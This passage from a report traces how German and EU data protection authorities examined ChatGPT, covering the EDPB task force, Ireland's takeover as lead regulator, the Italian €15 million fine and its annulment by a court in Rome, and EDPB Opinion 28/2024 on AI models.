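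**Measures during training.** The ULD expected OpenAI's answers about training to be revealing, because this is when a developer decides whether a model learns from personal or otherwise sensitive data. Those decisions matter even more given the HBDI's view that training usually can't be completely undone. If OpenAI removes a patient's name from the text before training, it doesn't need to block the name in the output later, and the patient doesn't have to discover the problem and complain. If the filter misses her name, she has to rely on the rights that OpenAI found difficult to fulfil. General assurances about filtering would not have let the authorities judge how often the filter missed such data.

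Some of the 79 questions may reflect new developments rather than gaps in the replies. The ULD observed that providers kept adding functions and that new methods of attack and new legal problems kept emerging. In September 2023, for example, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to handle images and spoken conversation. A photograph of a stranger raises issues that a questionnaire about text did not need to cover. Because the product changed between letters, an answer that was complete in June could be out of date by October.

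### A question in the Hessian parliament

Eight months later, on 19 June 2024, the politician Stirböck tried to find out what OpenAI had said by submitting nine questions to the government of Hesse. He first asked how it rated OpenAI's responses to the commissioner, then about health data and other special categories of data, correction, erasure and access, and the use of people's conversations for further training. He also asked how the Hessian authority coordinated its supervision with other European authorities, and what sanctions the government planned.

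Poseck, the interior minister, replied on 1 August that only the independent commissioner could examine such matters. He answered the other eight questions together, but in substance addressed only the last, which was about the state's own employees. He wrote that they had to follow data protection law at work and that the government would give them model rules for using generative AI, based partly on guidance the DSK had published in May. Teachers already had a handout on AI in schools.

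Poseck did not describe how the authorities coordinated their work, though he could have done so without passing judgement on OpenAI. He also did not say whether anyone in the government had read the company's replies. More than a year after OpenAI had sent them, the government told Stirböck nothing about their contents.

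## How did the inquiry connect with the European task force, and what became of it?

Stirböck got no answer to his question about how Hesse coordinated its supervision with the rest of Europe. The main forum for that coordination was the EDPB's task force on ChatGPT, which published preliminary views in May 2024 but had no power to rule on the company. In February 2024, OpenAI had gained a recognised establishment in Ireland, which made the Irish data protection authority its lead regulator in the EU. No German authority appears to have announced a finding, order or fine against OpenAI, or the end of its proceedings. Italy's authority fined the company, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026 because the case should have gone to Ireland.

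### The task force

Spain's data protection authority had asked the EDPB to take up ChatGPT because of its "large potential impact on the public's privacy rights". The technology site Gizmodo reported that the EDPB announced the task force on 13 April 2023 in a two-sentence statement.

The EDPB did not spell out the task force's mandate until 16 January 2024. Its members were to exchange information about their dealings with OpenAI and their enforcement work, coordinate what they told the public, and quickly list the issues that needed a common approach. The national authorities remained in charge of the investigations and, according to the EDPB, were using their powers to demand information and carry out audits.

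A German state authority that wanted to act consistently with the other data protection authorities therefore had to coordinate first through the DSK AI task force and then with the authorities of the other EU countries.

### The common questionnaire

The task force annexed a common questionnaire to its report of 23 May 2024. According to the law firm Philip Lee, it has five pages of detailed questions. Several authorities sent it to OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT*. The EDPB presented it as a possible basis for exchanges with the company, in an announcement reproduced in PONT Data&Privacy's *EDPB report on the work of the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024). Authorities could therefore write their own questions too, as the Germans did.

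According to The Decoder, the common questionnaire covers subjects such as the legal basis, transparency, security, storage periods and data subjects' rights. The German authorities asked about all of these in April 2023. Any regulator who works through the GDPR article by article will arrive at the same subjects, so the overlap does not show that the German authorities wrote or influenced the European version. Baden-Württemberg and Rhineland-Palatinate were also in contact with the task force from the start, so either side could have influenced the other.

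The German authorities and the European task force divided up OpenAI's activities differently. The Germans asked about collecting data, training, storage and the processing of users' data. The task force's report distinguished five stages: collecting training data, preparing and filtering it, training, handling prompts and output, and training on prompts. The European division is more useful in treating filtering as a step that OpenAI has to justify and document separately, and in separating answering a user's message from reusing that message to improve the model. The German division has the advantage of covering storage separately, since OpenAI may keep the text it collected long after training a model on it.

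### What the task force thought of ChatGPT

Ashurst's *EDPB ChatGPT Taskforce Report* explains that the task force neither accepted nor rejected OpenAI's claim that legitimate interests gave it a legal basis for processing both scraped data and what users typed in or uploaded. The task force said that the balance between the company's interests and people's rights depended partly on what people could reasonably expect, and that adequate safeguards could tip it in OpenAI's favour.

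*First GDPR compliance report by the European 'ChatGPT Taskforce'* (2024), a bulletin from the barristers at 5 Essex Chambers, quotes examples of measures developers can take. They can define precisely what they collect, leave out certain categories of data, and exclude sources such as public social media profiles. They can also delete or anonymise personal data before training. According to *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*, by the law firm William Fry, OpenAI bears the burden of proving that its measures work.

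The task force was firmer about special categories of data, such as information about someone's health or religion. This information does not count as manifestly made public just because anyone can read it on the web. The person must have intended to publish it, so the Kassel choir's page about its treasurer does not qualify. The task force suggested filtering out special-category data automatically.

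The task force said that fairness bars a company from passing its own risks on to users, so OpenAI cannot escape responsibility by writing in its terms that users are responsible for what they enter. If someone pastes a colleague's medical history into ChatGPT and OpenAI trains on it, OpenAI is responsible for that training. This is sensible because OpenAI offers ChatGPT to the public and can predict that people will enter personal information.

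Global Relay reported that the task force also wanted providers to tell users explicitly that generated text may be "biased or made up". The task force said such warnings help users avoid misunderstanding ChatGPT's output but are "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024).

This was the task force's most important finding for the German inquiry. A warning may stop a careful employer from believing that an applicant has a criminal record, but the statement about the applicant is still false. The finding also weakens the argument that nobody should expect facts from a language model. But it leaves open how accurate a chatbot has to be. No language model gets everything right, so no provider could comply if a single false sentence about a person were a violation.

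The task force called it imperative that data subjects can exercise their rights easily. It noted that OpenAI suggested erasure when the company could not correct a mistake, but did not decide whether this was lawful.

Critics objected that the report left open whether scraping the web to train ChatGPT was lawful. Global Relay counted this among the key legal issues that remained unresolved. The 5 Essex Chambers barristers were less concerned, and thought the EDPB was creating a way for AI companies to comply with the GDPR rather than simply declaring that scraping has no legal basis.

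The task force had good reason to hold back, because the balancing test depends on what OpenAI collected and removed, and the national authorities were still investigating that. Still, after 13 months it could have said which safeguards it considered indispensable. Developers, and authorities deciding whether to issue an order, could read its examples as either requirements or suggestions. Several national authorities had reportedly been waiting for the task force to finish before going further, so its restraint also delayed their cases.

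The task force's report was preliminary, and the EDPB said that it did not prejudge the analysis each authority would make in its own investigation. Legally, a German authority could still reach a different conclusion, and OpenAI had no decision to comply with or challenge in court. The GDPR also allows the EDPB to issue guidelines and formal opinions, and to settle disputes between national authorities over cross-border cases with binding decisions. The report had less force than any of these. Ignoring it was still a risk for a company, because it showed what the regulators had been able to agree on.

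### Ireland takes over

OpenAI founded its subsidiary OpenAI Ireland on 24 March 2023, four days after the ChatGPT leak and almost a month before the German letters. The company gave this date to the Tribunale di Roma (2026), which heard its case against the Italian fine. For the one-stop-shop to apply, the data processing must take place in the context of the establishment's activities, so registering a company is not enough. Ireland's Data Protection Commission formally recognised OpenAI Ireland as an establishment under the GDPR only on 15 February 2024.

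From that day, the Irish authority was the lead authority for OpenAI's processing across the EU. The German authorities still receive complaints from people in their states. They can also object to an Irish draft decision, and if the two sides cannot agree, the EDPB decides.

The German authorities can rarely issue orders to OpenAI on their own any more. One exception covers cases that substantially affect people in only one country, which hardly applies to a chatbot that works the same way everywhere. Another, in Article 66 of the GDPR, allows temporary measures for up to three months when an authority sees an urgent need to protect people. Hamburg's commissioner used it against Facebook in 2021, in a dispute over WhatsApp users' data.

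It was less clear what should happen to investigations of earlier processing. *EDPB Taskforce Report Highlights GDPR Compliance Issues for ChatGPT*, an article by the AI auditing firm BABL AI, states that national authorities were to finish their own cases even after the move. This would have kept the German inquiry open, since both questionnaires concerned ChatGPT as it worked in 2023. Hamburg's commissioner had based his jurisdiction on OpenAI having no establishment in the EU. That reasoning no longer applied to new processing, but it could still support proceedings about earlier processing.

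In practice, past data processing is hard to separate from current processing. Suppose OpenAI trained a model in 2022 and still offered it in March 2024. It had finished collecting the training text long before the Irish authority took over, but it was still using the model to produce answers, some of them about people mentioned in that text. A German order about the collection alone would have left the answers to Ireland, although both raise the question of whether OpenAI was allowed to use the data.

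### The Italian fine and the judgment in Rome

The Italian case tested whether a national authority could still decide such matters. The Garante asked OpenAI for more information on 6 October 2023, the same month the Germans sent their second list, and received a reply on 20 November. It notified OpenAI of the alleged violations on 26 January 2024, three weeks before the Irish authority took over.

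The decision followed on 2 November 2024. In Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), the authority traces the case to press reports about the technical faults of March 2023, but most of its findings concerned other matters. It found that OpenAI had

- failed to notify it of the leak
- not shown that it had identified a legal basis for training before it started processing personal data
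- informed people inadequately in its privacy policy
- provided no system for checking users' ages
- not carried out an information campaign that the Garante had ordered in April 2023.

The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet. The second finding answered a central question of the German inquiry, at least for the period before training. OpenAI could have had a good argument for relying on legitimate interests and still have broken the rules by not working it out before training began.

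OpenAI challenged the decision in court. In March 2025 the Tribunale di Roma suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount, and on 18 March 2026 it annulled the decision. The judge, Damiana Colla, accepted OpenAI's first argument, that the Garante was no longer competent, and did not examine the others.

The GDPR has no express rule for cases where a company gains its first European establishment during an investigation. The court therefore relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, under which pending proceedings pass to the authority in the new establishment's country unless another authority has already taken a final decision. The opinion is not binding legislation, but the court treated it as an authoritative guide. The Garante had opened its case lawfully in January 2024 but should have handed it to Ireland in February.

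The Garante had tried to divide the case by sending Ireland its files on continuing violations and keeping those on violations it considered complete before 15 February 2024. It pointed out that the EDPB had written its opinion mainly with continuing violations in mind. The court replied that "mainly" does not mean "only". It also objected that an authority would have to examine a violation in detail just to find out whether it was competent to examine it, and that several authorities could end up with parts of the same case.

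The court's rule is easier to apply, as the example of the 2022 model shows, but it lets a company under investigation move its pending cases to another country by opening an establishment there. PPC Land headlined its article *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. OpenAI's move seems less calculated, because the company founded its Irish subsidiary before Italy's ban, but the effect was the same. The Garante had spent 20 months investigating when it issued its fine, and nobody has ruled on whether its findings were right. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) called the judgment a procedural defeat that amounts in practice to a defeat on the merits.

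Under Italian procedure, the Garante can challenge such a judgment only before the Court of Cassation, and only on points of law. OpenAI owes nothing unless that court reverses the judgment. The fine had been the only final GDPR decision on ChatGPT in Europe, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The Irish authority had therefore not reached a final decision by March 2026, two years after taking over.

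### Europe's rules for AI models

In September 2024 the Irish authority asked the EDPB for a formal opinion on AI models in general, and the EDPB adopted Opinion 28/2024 that December. ULD's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025* (2025) describes the opinion's three subjects: when a model is anonymous, when developers can rely on legitimate interests, and what follows if they trained a model unlawfully.

The EDPB wants authorities to judge anonymity case by case. They must consider whether anyone could identify people from the model and whether users could extract personal data by querying it. This is hard to reconcile with Hamburg's view that language models never store personal data. The ULD, by contrast, had argued that a model trained on personal data must be assumed to retain information about people. It also doubted that alignment could reliably stop a model from disclosing that information.

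The EDPB confirmed the three-step test for legitimate interests and asked authorities to consider what people expect, the context in which a company collected the data, and the measures it took to reduce risks. It also found that unlawful training can make later use of a model unlawful, unless the developer has demonstrably anonymised the model. A hospital or city council that uses another provider's model may therefore need to consider how it was trained.

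The ULD pointed out that German organisations remain responsible for the systems they use, although often only the provider has the essential information about the training data. The German authorities had asked OpenAI for this kind of information.

The opinion gives authorities better criteria for judging ChatGPT but does not apply them to it. In February 2025 the EDPB widened the task force's scope from ChatGPT to enforcing data protection law against AI in general.

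### The German proceedings after 2023

The HBDI's review was still open at the end of 2023, six weeks before Ireland took over. If the Cross-Border Data Forum was right about the Italian decision, no German authority, including those in Hesse and Rhineland-Palatinate, had issued a final order or fine by March 2026.

Their annual reports show little sign of further activity. Hamburg's report for 2023 has a section headed "Prüfung von ChatGPT" (examination of ChatGPT). The AI chapter of the next report, HmbBfDI's *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2024* (2025), has sections on the EDPB's opinion, on AI at Meta and X, and on a chatbot for Hamburg's own administration. Thuringia's TLfDI included a section on the task force's interim report in its *7. Tätigkeitsbericht zum Datenschutz nach der DS-GVO 2024* (2025). Neither ChatGPT nor OpenAI appears in the table of contents or index of the ULD's report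 for 2024 or of its *Tätigkeitsbericht 2026* (2026), which covers 2025.

Most likely, the German files went to Ireland or work on them stopped when Ireland took over. The Tribunale di Roma noted that other authorities, which it did not name, had given up their proceedings against OpenAI in favour of the Irish authority and sent it everything they had gathered. A German authority that followed the EDPB's 2019 opinion would have done the same, because none had taken a final decision by 15 February 2024. The Rome judgment does not bind German authorities or courts, but a German authority that tried to fine OpenAI for its conduct in 2023 would now face the same objection.

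The German authorities also had a lot of other work. The ULD dealt with 1,344 complaints in 2023 and 2,276 in 2025. It thinks AI may have contributed to the increase by helping people write complaints. Through the DSK, the authorities turned to guidance that applies to many systems. In June 2025 they published recommendations on technical and organisational measures for developing and running AI systems, and in October they published guidance on chatbots that look up information in an organisation's own documents.

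Germany may also change who handles such inquiries. The federal and state governments plan to reform the supervision of private companies by the end of 2027, possibly by giving the federal commissioner more responsibility or by letting one state authority act for the others. The ULD favours the second option for cases that are similar in every state, under the motto "Einer prüft für alle" (one examines for all).
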